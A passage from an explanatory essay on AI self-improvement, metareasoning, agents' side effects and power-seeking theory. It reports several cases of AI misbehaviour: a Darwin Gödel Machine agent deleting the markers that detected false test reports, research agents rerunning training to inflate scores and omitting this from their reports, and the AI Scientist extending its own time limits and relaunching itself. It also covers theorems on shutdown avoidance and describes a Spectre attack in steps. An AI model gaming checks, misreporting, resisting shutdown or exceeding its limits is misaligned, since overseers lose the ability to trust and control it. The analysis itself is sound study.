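This is probably because people had already done the hard part by choosing the available layers and connections from designs they knew to work. Most combinations were therefore fairly good, so the argument's first premise, that computations differ in value, was nearly false among them. Early stopping, a simple choice based on results so far, still saved a lot of work.

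The results came out at a time of great optimism. In January 2019 François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, predicted that automated search would entirely replace the training and design tricks of 2015–2019 in less than ten years. Branwen quotes him as describing the future as "no alchemy, just clean APIs, and quite a bit of compute".

Chollet's prediction has about two years left and has not come true yet. Most language models are still transformers, which people designed in 2017, and DeepSeek's researchers wrote the GRPO formula themselves. The prediction may still come true, since language models can write new training code, but probably not through the methods of 2019, which could only choose from options that people had written.

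### Discovered rules and rewritten code

Researchers at Google DeepMind made the older approach work much better by giving the search more freedom. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues used a neural network, called the meta-network, to find the learning rule for game-playing agents. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people decide what an agent should predict, such as its future reward, and how to correct the predictions. In this system, the agents also output lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. The meta-network takes an agent's actions, outputs and rewards, and produces targets for the agent's next update. The researchers adjusted the meta-network according to how well the agents scored after learning from those targets.

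The rule it learned on 57 Atari games outperformed every human-written rule on those games, including that of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero. It also beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of games not used to discover it, whereas early learned optimizers had often failed on new tasks. Training on a wider set of games produced a rule that carried over better to other environments. However, these rules were learned on video games, where a program can run millions of trials and get an exact score.

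AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) has language models edit code directly. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an automatic test that scores the result. The system picks good earlier versions from a database, prompts Google's Gemini models to suggest changes, tests each new version and stores the ones worth building on.

One of the programs AlphaEvolve improved was part of the software used to train Gemini, the family of models AlphaEvolve runs on. The new version split large matrix multiplications into smaller blocks more efficiently, which made that operation 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Given these figures, the operation must have taken about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. Saving 1% is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but it is a small step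 toward runaway self-improvement, and the next 1% has to come from some other piece of code.

### Models that choose changes to themselves

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write its own training data. Their method, SEAL, works like this for a passage of new information:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a "self-edit", usually a list of facts that follow from it.
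2. A program trains a copy of the model on the self-edit.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. After several attempts, the researchers train the original model to write self-edits more like those that led to the best scores.

Before training on the passage, a model with 7 billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised its score only to 33.5%. Adding the model's own notes raised the score to 39.7%, or to 47.0% after the model had learned to write better notes. Notes written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%. In a separate test on visual puzzles, a smaller model also chose training settings such as the learning rate. It solved 72.5% of a small, easy selection of puzzles, compared with 20% before it had learned to make those choices.

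SEAL's main weakness was forgetting. As the model learned one passage after another, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones. The reward did not penalize this because it scored each self-edit only by how it affected the model's answers about a single passage.

A related approach applies to the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge collection of text. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) shows that a model with a fixed supply of human text can improve by writing more text and training on it, without help from a stronger model. Yang also used AI to search among learning algorithms, and it covered more configurations than researchers could explore by hand.

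The Darwin Gödel Machine changes its code instead of its weights. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces that proof with a test. The system is a coding agent made of a frozen language model and ordinary software that gives the model its tools and instructions. The agent reads records of its own failures, proposes an improvement and rewrites that software. An outer program tests the new agent on programming problems and archives it if it still works. Any archived agent, even one that scored poorly, can become the starting point for another.

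After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, up from 20%. On a second benchmark, covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had started trying several solutions and comparing them. Versions of the experiment without self-modification or without the archive did worse.

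In another experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop its agents from falsely reporting that they had run tests. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring code used to detect false reports.

### Whose computation changes

The table sorts these systems by what they change and how a change becomes permanent.

| System | What changes | Source of the change | What makes it permanent |
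|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with Adam | A network's weights | A formula that people wrote | Every update stays |
| VeLO | Another network's weights | A trained formula | Every update stays |
| Zoph and Le's search | Another network's design | The controller | Engineers use the most accurate design |
| AlphaEvolve, applied to Gemini's training | Code that trains later models | Current Gemini models | Automatic tests, then engineers |
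| SEAL | The model's own weights | The model's notes and settings | A program trains the model on them |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own tools and instructions | The agent | An outer program tests and stores it |

When a person runs Adam on a network, this doesn't give the network internal agency. The network doesn't choose the updates, and Adam only applies a formula to the latest gradients. The trained network may later choose its own computations, as R1-Zero does, but that depends on what it learned, not on being trained by an optimizer.

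A model that improves another model may well choose changes for their expected results. Zoph and Le's controller does this in a simple way, and the models in AlphaEvolve do it in a more sophisticated way. But they are choosing another program's computation, so this isn't internal agency either. It is closer to an ordinary action on another program. Nor would a calculator gain internal agency just because another system had cleverly redesigned it.

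SEAL and the Darwin Gödel Machine have internal agency, because each makes choices that are meant to change its own later computation. SEAL has less of it, because although its model can write any notes, it writes them out of trained habit, each note serves a single passage, and the researchers' program does the rest. The Darwin Gödel Machine can choose from a much wider range of changes. It also looks for the cause of a failure and proposes a change that should prevent it, which is a form of prediction. Its changes last and later changes build on them, but it can't alter its language model or the outer program that picks the next agent to modify.

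The difficult case is a model that helps to build its successor. The Gemini models in AlphaEvolve helped to speed up the training of later models but gained nothing from it. The company as a whole, including its staff and models, can be said to change its own training, but this was equally true when the staff wrote all the code. The argument about tools depends on how many of the decisions have moved from the staff to the models.

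### How much of the research AI now directs

AI companies disagree about how far this has gone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and says that "we are not there yet". But Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025.

When a research team writes code faster, its progress speeds up by a smaller factor. If coding takes half of the team's time and becomes eight times as fast while everything else stays the same, Amdahl's law implies that the team works only about 1.8 times as fast overall.

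Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, though AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a much weaker definition than Anthropic's, so the two statements are compatible. AI may do a large part of the work without noticeably speeding up overall progress, especially if each new gain is harder to find than the last. A remark in an interview is also weaker evidence than a formal assessment.

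The evidence for a real speedup is strongest at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of access to the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate did double, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

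These numbers are very uncertain. When METR included models from all developers in the calculation, the estimate fell to 1.4. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes the report as a serious warning. He notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

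OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some evidence of who chooses the research, which none of these estimates shows. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent labor for every workday of human labor. The agents wrote code, gave technical help and monitored training runs. High-level planning made up a minimal share of their output, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

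Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November, OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models. In metareasoning terms, the agents now carry out many of the computations in AI research, but people still choose most of the important ones. OpenAI aims to change this with an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

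### Agents in charge of their own experiments

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes what happened when agents did get to choose. The research group Epoch AI asked two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a new technique for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. Epoch compared the results with a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

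Fable 5's technique gave no improvement. Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. The figure drops to 15% after equalizing running times and excluding the gain from repeated runs. Sol's technique also seems to have come from older methods that Sol already had access to.

The models evidently had trouble both thinking of a research idea and carrying it out. Two newer models had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of all by rebuilding part of the published technique without saying so, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper's full text.

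They were better at raising their scores. When progress stalled, both models repeated almost identical training runs, and their written reasoning shows they knew that this would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If random variation gives each run a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, with no improvement in the method. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

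These choices of computation were internal agency, because the agents made them for their expected results. They worked by improving the measured results instead of the method, much as one Darwin Gödel Machine agent did when it deleted the markers. An agent that runs its own experiments also produces the evidence about whether they succeeded. Epoch's researchers therefore had to check every result themselves, which took some of the time the agents were supposed to save.

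## Computations that affect the outside world

The agents in Epoch AI's experiment had no internet access, so little of what they computed could affect anything beyond Epoch's own machines. Many other agents search the web, install software and keep notes while they work. The theory of metareasoning fits these agents less well because it assumes that a computation changes only beliefs.

Callaway and colleagues define the states of the metalevel decision problem as sets of beliefs. Hay and colleagues separate choosing computations from choosing "an action to execute in the real world". Karnofsky draws the same distinction. Tallinn objected to it in 2011, arguing that calculating is itself an activity in the world.

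The assumption can make a program overvalue a computation. Suppose a web search would improve the expected answer by 0.3 and take time worth 0.2. Its value is 0.1, so the program should run it. If the search also reveals a client's secret, doing the client 5 units of harm, the formula still gives 0.1 unless somebody subtracts that harm too. A side effect is any change a computation makes outside the answer it returns. Representing side effects requires a state with two parts, (b, w), where b is the program's belief state and w is the condition of everything else. A computation is purely internal only if it leaves w unchanged.

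### Shared machines

Every computation affects the outside world to some degree. It uses energy, and on a shared computer it also takes processor time and memory that other programs could have used. For example, when a looped language model processes a batch of 32 tokens, each for a different user, one slow token can delay the other 31 users' answers. The cost in the theory usually represents the program's own lost time, not other users'. Operators can still limit these effects with ordinary quotas, because the effects depend on how much a program computes and hardly at all on what it computes.

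Computers also leak information as they work. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) mentions earlier research that recovered cryptographic keys from a device's power consumption, electromagnetic radiation and sound.

### The Spectre flaw

Kocher and colleagues' own discovery involved computations that were supposed to leave no trace. A processor often reaches an "if" in a program before it has the number that decides which path to take, because fetching a number from main memory can take several hundred clock cycles. Instead of waiting, it guesses the path from past outcomes, saves a copy of its registers (the small stores that hold the numbers it is working on) and computes ahead. This technique, called speculative execution, is a very simple way of choosing computations by their expected usefulness. If the guess was wrong, the processor restores the registers, and the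 program continues as if nothing had happened.

However, the processor doesn't restore its cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. One version of the attack works like this:

1. A program has a secret in its memory. It also has a routine that looks up item number x in a list, after checking that the list has that many items.
2. The attacker requests valid items until the processor expects the check to succeed.
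3. The attacker then requests an x far past the end of the list, where the secret is.
4. Before the check finishes, the processor reads the secret and uses it to pick a position in a second list. This copies the data at that position into the cache.
5. The check fails and the processor discards its results, but the data stay in the cache.
6. The attacker times how long it takes to read each position in the second list. The fast one reveals the secret.

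Kocher and colleagues repeated this to read the entire memory of a test program. A version written in JavaScript, the language of web pages, read data from the browser running it. The researchers found the flaw in processors from Intel and AMD and in phone chips based on ARM designs. Engineers already knew that processors briefly compute the wrong thing, but assumed this was harmless because the results were thrown away. *SoK* (2021), a survey of software defenses, points out that clearing the cache after each wrong guess wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the changes can also leak during the speculation itself.

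Spectre needs an attacker to measure the traces, so it is very different from a program that takes over hardware. But it shows that a computation can change the machine in a way that matters even when it leaves every variable in the program unchanged.

### Actions that help with thinking

A program can also change its surroundings on purpose to compute better, as people do to think better. *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (Kirsh and Maglio, 1994) defines an epistemic action as a physical action whose main function is to improve thinking by reducing the memory it needs, the number of steps or the chance of error. For example, someone might tie a string around a finger as a reminder. A pragmatic action instead brings someone closer to a physical goal.

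Their evidence came from Tetris, a video game in which the player turns and shifts falling shapes to fill rows. If players decided where a shape should go and then turned it only as far as necessary, a shape with four orientations would need 1.5 turns on average. Players turned shapes more than that, and sometimes started before the whole shape was visible. An early turn exposes the hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Players turned early more often when doing so was informative, because the visible part fitted several shapes and its column didn't help distinguish them.

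A player can also turn a shape on the screen instead of imagining it turned. Pressing a key can make a quarter turn in as little as 100 milliseconds. Kirsh and Maglio estimated, from a pilot test with three players, that making the same turn mentally takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds.

A player may also move a shape left and straight back, which leaves the board unchanged but may teach the player something. Kirsh and Maglio concluded that a model of planning must track both the physical state and the player's information. They reached the pair (b, w) from the opposite direction, by adding b to planning theories that had left it out. They acknowledged that one action can serve both functions, which often makes it hard to tell why a player took it. The circles the Sokoban network walked while its plan grew fit their definition well.

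Saving a note is an epistemic action with more lasting effects. The note can change which computations the program chooses in later runs, which may be for other people. A mistaken note can cause errors in every later run that reads it until somebody deletes it. The metalevel decision problem ends when the program answers, so a note saved for next week has no value in it.

### Read-only requests

Looking something up on the web seems closer to reading than to acting. The web's technical standard, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), supports this impression. It defines a request as "safe" if it is essentially read-only, meaning that it isn't intended to change anything on the server. GET, the request that fetches an ordinary web page, is safe. Developers can therefore let search engines visit pages automatically, and let browsers load pages before anyone clicks on them, without worrying about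 doing harm.

But the definition covers only what the client asks for, so a safe request can still have side effects. Most servers add a line to a log for every request, and Fielding counts this as safe even though a full log could crash the server. Following an advertisement's link often charges the advertiser. Some websites put commands into their addresses, such as "page?do=delete", so a program that follows every link to build a search index could delete the site's pages. Fielding sensibly makes the site's owner responsible for preventing this, but that doesn't restore pages that have already been deleted.

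A request also reveals what the client is looking for. Search terms are often part of the web address, which servers are more likely to log than the body of a request. Partly for this reason, *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) adds a safe request that carries the search terms in its body. The server still receives the search terms, and it may create new pages where the results can be retrieved.

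AI agents' web searches have already left public traces. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes shopping sites that turn search queries into permanent pages, even when no product matches. One such query was about an anonymous eighth grader's first blog post. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* compares these pages to the scent trails that ants leave for each other, since repeated test runs leave pieces of the agents' searches in public web addresses. It leaves open whether agents could use such pages to coordinate.

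### Running code with a network connection

Code can do much more than a search query can. A script with a network connection and the right passwords can upload files, send messages or rent computers, and the agent may describe all of this as part of working out an answer.

In *Correct Answers, Closed Gates*, Song, Peng and colleagues (2026) study agents that operate apps and websites through the screen, including sites that try to block bots. They use metareasoning theory to guide when an agent should reason, call a tool, gather evidence or check a result. But they warn that these steps "are not all purely internal computations". An agent may have to interact with a page to see what it needs, and a single tool call can both return information and operate the screen. They therefore distinguish calling a tool from interacting with the environment. A log of only the names of the tools an agent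 called could miss most of what it did.

### Predictions that change what they predict

People act on a tool's answers even if it has no network connection, and this sometimes changes the facts the answers were about. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that a system that can't act directly can still shape what people believe and which options they consider, and that people who rely on it may stop checking its advice.

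Suppose a bridge will have a 30-minute delay if nobody publishes a forecast, and each minute of predicted delay keeps enough drivers away to cut the real delay by half a minute. If the forecast is p minutes, the real delay is 30 − p/2. A forecast of 30 minutes produces a delay of 15. The only accurate forecast is 20, because 30 − 20/2 = 20. A program trained on the results of its published forecasts would tend to learn to forecast 20 minutes, even if it had no representation of how its forecasts affect the delay.

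This is harmless, and probably useful to drivers. It becomes more worrying when several forecasts could come true. Suppose customers trust a program that rates banks. If it predicts that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. If it predicts survival, they stay calm and the bank survives 90% of the time. A program that chooses the forecast most likely to be right would predict failure, and would usually cause it. Cutting off the network does not remove this incentive, because the program needs access only to its readers. Some question-answering designs do try to remove it.

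### A melting point in five steps

Suppose a chemist asks a research tool for a compound's melting point. The tool reasons in writing, searches for the compound, runs a script to compare the published values, installs a package that reads tables in old papers, and saves a note about which source was wrong. The table classifies these steps by their effects.

| Step | Internal or external? | What an observer would need to know |
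|---|---|---|
| Reasons in writing | Internal, apart from using shared resources | Whether anyone else, or another program, reads the text |
| Searches for the compound | External, unless it searches a local copy | What the query contains, who receives it and how long they keep it |
| Runs a script | Internal if the script only reads the values and calculates | What the code does, and which files and connections it can use |
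| Installs a package | External if it comes from a public site; it also changes the workspace | Where the package comes from, what it runs during installation and who else uses the workspace |
| Saves a note | Internal during this run, external to it afterwards | How long the note lasts, and which later runs or people can read it |

The purpose of all five steps is to improve the tool's own computation, now or in a later run, but the table describes their effects. A competitor could learn from the search which compound the company is studying, even though the tool ran it only to get a number. The terms "internal action", "epistemic action" and "safe request" classify a step by its purpose, so a step that fits any of them may still affect the outside world.

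Most of the information the observer needs is missing from the tool's written reasoning, and the tool may not have it either. For example, the tool has no way to check what a search company does with its logs.

### Two boundaries

Where we draw the system's boundary also matters. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* places it between the trained model and the software around it. The model's requests to search, save a note or run code cross this boundary in a form that software can read, so developers can log them, restrict them or run them in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the machine.

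The line between the model and the software that carries out its requests doesn't separate harmless steps from consequential ones, because a calculator and a bank transfer are both on the software side. For tool AI, the more important boundary is between the whole system and the rest of the world.

The inner line is also getting harder to see. As developers train models on long sequences of tool use, the models learn to make choices that the surrounding software used to make, such as which tool to call, when to stop and what to remember. Companies may increasingly sell the model and its software as one product, which would hide the line from outside developers. The paper predicts that control will keep moving into the model unless people deliberately resist it. Inspectors would then have to rely more on the outer boundary.

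### What isolation can enforce, and what it costs

Engineers can enforce much of that outer boundary. They can disconnect the tool from the network, give it a stored copy of the documents it needs, and erase its workspace, packages and notes after every question. They can also set quotas on the time and energy it uses. The chemist's search would then run on the stored copy and reveal nothing to outsiders.

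Isolation by software alone is weaker. Spectre attacks undermined the separation between programs on the same machine, including the containers commonly used to isolate them. A tool that writes and runs its own code could in principle carry out such an attack itself. Separate hardware with no secrets on it removes most of this risk, but no form of isolation stops people from acting on the tool's answer.

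How much a tool loses by being isolated from the outside world depends on its task. DeepSeek's R1 did well in mathematics contests without any tools, because the questions contained everything it needed. But an isolated tool can't find out whether a bridge is open this morning. In processors, preventing speculative execution would close the leak but leave the chip idle for hundreds of cycles at a time. Kocher and colleagues expected a sound solution to require new chip designs.

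The Tetris experiment comes close to measuring this directly, though in people. Turning a shape by a quarter on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, even allowing 200 to choose the key, while turning it mentally takes 800 to 1,200. At medium speed, the shape falls five to eight squares during a mental turn, so someone who had to finish thinking before touching the keys would play much worse.

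For AI agents, the evidence is indirect. Isolation can't fully explain Fable 5's failure in Epoch's experiment, since the model also fell short when it had the full text of the paper. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* lists as an open question whether keeping functions such as memory outside the model limits what a system can do. It also warns that clumsy software can make a model look less capable than it is, so a careless comparison could overstate the effect of isolation. A fair test would give the same model the same questions twice, once with the live web and once with a stored copy of it. Live access would probably help little with questions about melting points but a lot with questions about this week's prices.

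## Whether self-directed reasoners seek more time and computing power

The fifth premise is that internal agency carries the dangers of agency. In its strongest form, it holds that a system that plans its own computation will try to get more time and more computers. An effect the system aims for would be more alarming than an unintended one, such as a web search revealing a secret or a new package changing a shared machine.

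*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) in which Nick Bostrom describes how software could come to seek more computing power. A programmer specifies only what counts as a solution and leaves the software to find one. The software first plans its search, including which areas to explore first, what data to gather and how to use the available computing power. It accepts any plan that seems likely enough to produce a solution in the time allowed. One such plan might begin with acquiring more computers and getting rid of people who could interrupt the work. Bostrom expects plans like this to turn up once software is capable enough, and warns that carrying one out could cause an existential catastrophe. He suggests that if powerful tools may come to act like agents by accident, programmers would do better to build an agent on purpose, because they could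 then see more easily what determines its output.

Branwen turns this around and argues that developers can't get a very capable tool without letting it consider unusual plans.

Bostrom's story moves quickly from choosing computations to acting on the world. A planner can make that move only if its options include steps outside its own computation and something carries those steps out. An agent that writes and runs code with a network connection meets both conditions, while a database's query planner meets neither.

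### Resources as a means to almost any goal

An instrumental goal is something sought because it helps with many other goals. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that AI systems with very different goals would share several instrumental goals, including acquiring resources and using them efficiently. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot resists being switched off because it could no longer play. It also breaks into other machines and copies itself, because its goal gives it no reason not to. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to rob banks.

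LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions exceptions, such as an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, but treats them as rare. However, engineers often use a milder version of that goal. Any objective that subtracts a penalty for computation gives the system some reason to use less of it.

Omohundro also starts from a system that already acts in the world. His example is a chess-playing robot whose goal covers all the games it might ever play, so staying switched on and owning more hardware both help it. A program that recommends one move in one position could also benefit from more computing power, but its goal doesn't include future games. Omohundro's argument therefore applies to tools only if something gives them a longer-term goal or a way to act.

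### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They wanted to settle a dispute between researchers who expected capable agents to seek power and others who thought this fear came from imagining machines as people. They took a Markov decision process without rewards and asked what the best policy would look like under most possible reward functions.

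They defined the power of a state as the average reward an agent could get from then on if it always acted optimally, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state with no exit has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle permanently in the better of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

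A simple example illustrates the theorem. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward can go left, where it shuts down permanently, or right, where it can choose any of three other states and stay there. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four final states in 24 ways. The highest reward is on the right in 18 of them, so going right is best for three-quarters of the assignments.

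In the theorem, "most" means at least half of the ways to rearrange a reward function's rewards among the states. Under certain symmetry conditions, most rearrangements of any reward function favor the side with more options. Turner and colleagues conclude that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it best to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who stays alive can reach thousands of final situations, while dying immediately leads to only one, so most ways of scoring the game would reward staying alive.

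The most serious objection is that designers don't pick rewards by shuffling them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that it may be hard to write a reward function without bad incentives. The result also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If it cares only about the next state, and every state's reward comes from the same random distribution, neither side of a fork like this is more likely than the other to be best.

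The original theorem covers only perfectly optimal policies in fully observable environments with a finite number of states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends it to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected utility of the outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this to trained systems, but only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". It isn't clear how far they do, since habits can override a calculation, as when the chess network calculated the right move and then played a safer one.

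The theorem concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, so it also doesn't show that agents will collect computers. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say that nobody yet formally understands when seeking power takes power away from anyone else. They even give an example in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

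The theory of metareasoning gives nearly the opposite result for a tool that manages its own computation. Hay and colleagues proved that the best policy in the metalevel decision problem reaches the final state, which is to stop computing, with probability 1. Both theorems are correct. The earlier one applies to "most" reward functions, and a reward function that subtracts something for every computation is an exception that designers can choose deliberately.

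### Using all the computation on offer

A system can use all the computation it has without trying to get more. Graves wrote that a network with no limit on its steps will tend to ponder each input for as long as possible, because this delays a prediction that might be wrong. When he added a time penalty, his networks learned to take far fewer steps than the usual maximum of 100. The maximum mattered mainly at the start of training, before the networks had learned when to stop.

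The looped language model Ouro has the same problem. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, explain why its halting head, which they call an exit gate, would put all its weight on the last loop if they trained it only to improve predictions:

1. Later loops usually predict better at first, so training makes the gate favor them.
2. The gate's probabilities also determine how much each loop counts in training, so the later loops now get more of the training.
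3. This improves their predictions further, and the gate favors them even more.

To prevent this, Ouro's training rewards the gate for spreading its probability over all the loops. In the second stage of training, the gate learns to favor another loop only if that loop would reduce the prediction error by more than 0.005.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that the gate can also collapse in the other direction, learning early in training to stop after the first loop. The later loops then get no more training and stop improving, and the model becomes an ordinary transformer. This isn't visible in the error while it is happening. In runs without a warm-up phase, the gate recovered when the reward for spreading was large, but with a smaller reward it was still stuck when the run ended. In another run, with eight loops, predictions stopped improving after the third or fourth loop, yet the gate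 divided its probability evenly among loops four to eight.

These results come from feedback in training and don't show that the systems want more computation. They confirm that a system may use much more computation than it needs if nothing discourages it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero fits this pattern because it was not penalized for extra tokens until it reached its length limit, although other details of its training also affected how long it reasoned. None of these systems tried to get around its limit, and Ouro has no way to request a fifth loop.

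### How much computation is worth paying for

Hay and colleagues proved that a fixed price also limits how much computation a good reasoner will use. Let c be the price of each computation and N the number that the best policy runs. Let Uᵢ be the true value of option i and μᵢ its expected value before any computation. Then

E[N] ≤ (E[max Uᵢ] − max μᵢ)/c.

The expression in parentheses is the value of perfect information, or how much better the decision would be on average if the program knew every option's true value. The limit holds because a program can always stop at once and get max μᵢ, so the best policy must do at least that well after subtracting c for each computation. But no amount of computing can lead to a better choice than knowing all the true values. The total subtracted, c × E[N], therefore can't exceed the value of perfect information.

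In the earlier example with three options and L = 0, stopping at once is worth 1. With perfect information, the program would get 1.75 half the time, 1.5 a quarter of the time and 0.25 a quarter of the time, for an average of 1.3125, so perfect information is worth 0.3125. Each look in the original example subtracts 0.2 from the payoff, which makes the limit 0.3125/0.2, or about 1.6 looks. The table compares the limit with the best policy's behavior for several sizes of this deduction.

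| Price of a look | Limit on the average number of looks | Average under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.56 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 15.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.002 | 156 | 1.5 |

The best policy never comes close to 156 looks because there are only two things to look at. The demand for computation can grow much more when a program can keep running new simulations. Hay and colleagues also studied a choice between an option with a known success rate and one whose rate could be anything from 0 to 1. In that problem, the best policy runs at most 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, where c is the amount each simulation subtracts from the reward. This limit is 22 when c is 0.01 and 247 when c is 0.001.

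Demand is therefore finite at any fixed price above zero, but the limit grows without bound as the price approaches zero, and at zero the theorem gives no limit. A program gains nothing by continuing once it has completely settled a question, but many hard questions leave some doubt. Another check of a long proof or a forecast could always help a little, so a program that maximizes its expected score should run the check if it is free.

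The right penalty for computing time is hard to set. A model wastes computation if the penalty is too low and answers hastily if it is too high. Graves suggested that designers could choose the penalty in a principled way if they knew the relative financial cost of errors and computing time. Branwen adds that it should depend on what processors cost and how useful the results are to people.

### When the program can change the price

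The theorem assumes that the program can't alter c, the penalty for computing. Hay and colleagues also allow for a deadline or a budget, but they treat it as an external constraint. If the program can choose to change c, the calculation can give a very different result.

In the example with L = 0, each look subtracts 0.2 from the payoff, and the best policy is worth 1.05. Suppose the program can also take a step that subtracts 0.2 once and removes the deduction for all later looks. If it takes this step first, it can then learn everything and end up with 1.3125 − 0.2 = 1.1125. The best policy now starts with this step for the same reason that it would include any useful computation, and this requires no separate goal of acquiring resources.

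The incentive is limited, though. Free computation improves the result by only 0.2625 here, so penalizing the price change by more than that would remove the incentive. On any single question, extra computation can't be worth more than perfect information about that question. But if the change lasts for 100 similar questions and the program's objective covers all of them, the benefit rises to 26.25. The size of the incentive therefore depends heavily on what a system keeps between questions and how far ahead it plans.

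As with the web search that revealed a client's secret, the calculation omits any harm that the objective leaves out. If the step got free computing by taking over a hospital's server, the program would still choose that step, for a net gain of 0.0625. Omohundro warned that a capable system will treat any barrier as a problem to solve. His claim is plausible for a system that can plan ways around barriers, but it doesn't follow for one that can only choose from a fixed list of computations.

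### Reports of systems taking more

Several reports now describe AI systems going beyond the resources their developers meant them to use. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising AI behavior, mostly from the researchers involved. It concentrates on behavior that appeared during unrelated research and largely leaves out staged tests of harmful conduct. Collections like this show that a behavior can occur but not how often, because researchers rarely report the runs in which a system stayed within its limits.

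The best-known case about computing time comes from the AI Scientist, a Sakana AI system that generates research ideas, runs experiments on them and writes papers. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that when experiments ran past their time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it wrote code that kept relaunching itself until a person had to step in. In a third run, it saved its work so often that it filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

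Although this looks like the program in the example changing its own price, editing experiment code was the AI Scientist's job. A system that fixes failed programs may treat a time limit like any other cause of failure, and human programmers raise time limits too. The other two incidents didn't help the research and look like ordinary mistakes. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test, found many more mistakes. Coding errors stopped five of the 12 ideas the system tried, and it often cycled through faulty versions of the same code. The time-limit edits are therefore good evidence that a system may change a limit it can edit, but weak evidence of a plan to get more computation. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes the same behavior and recommends strict limits on storage, processes and internet access.

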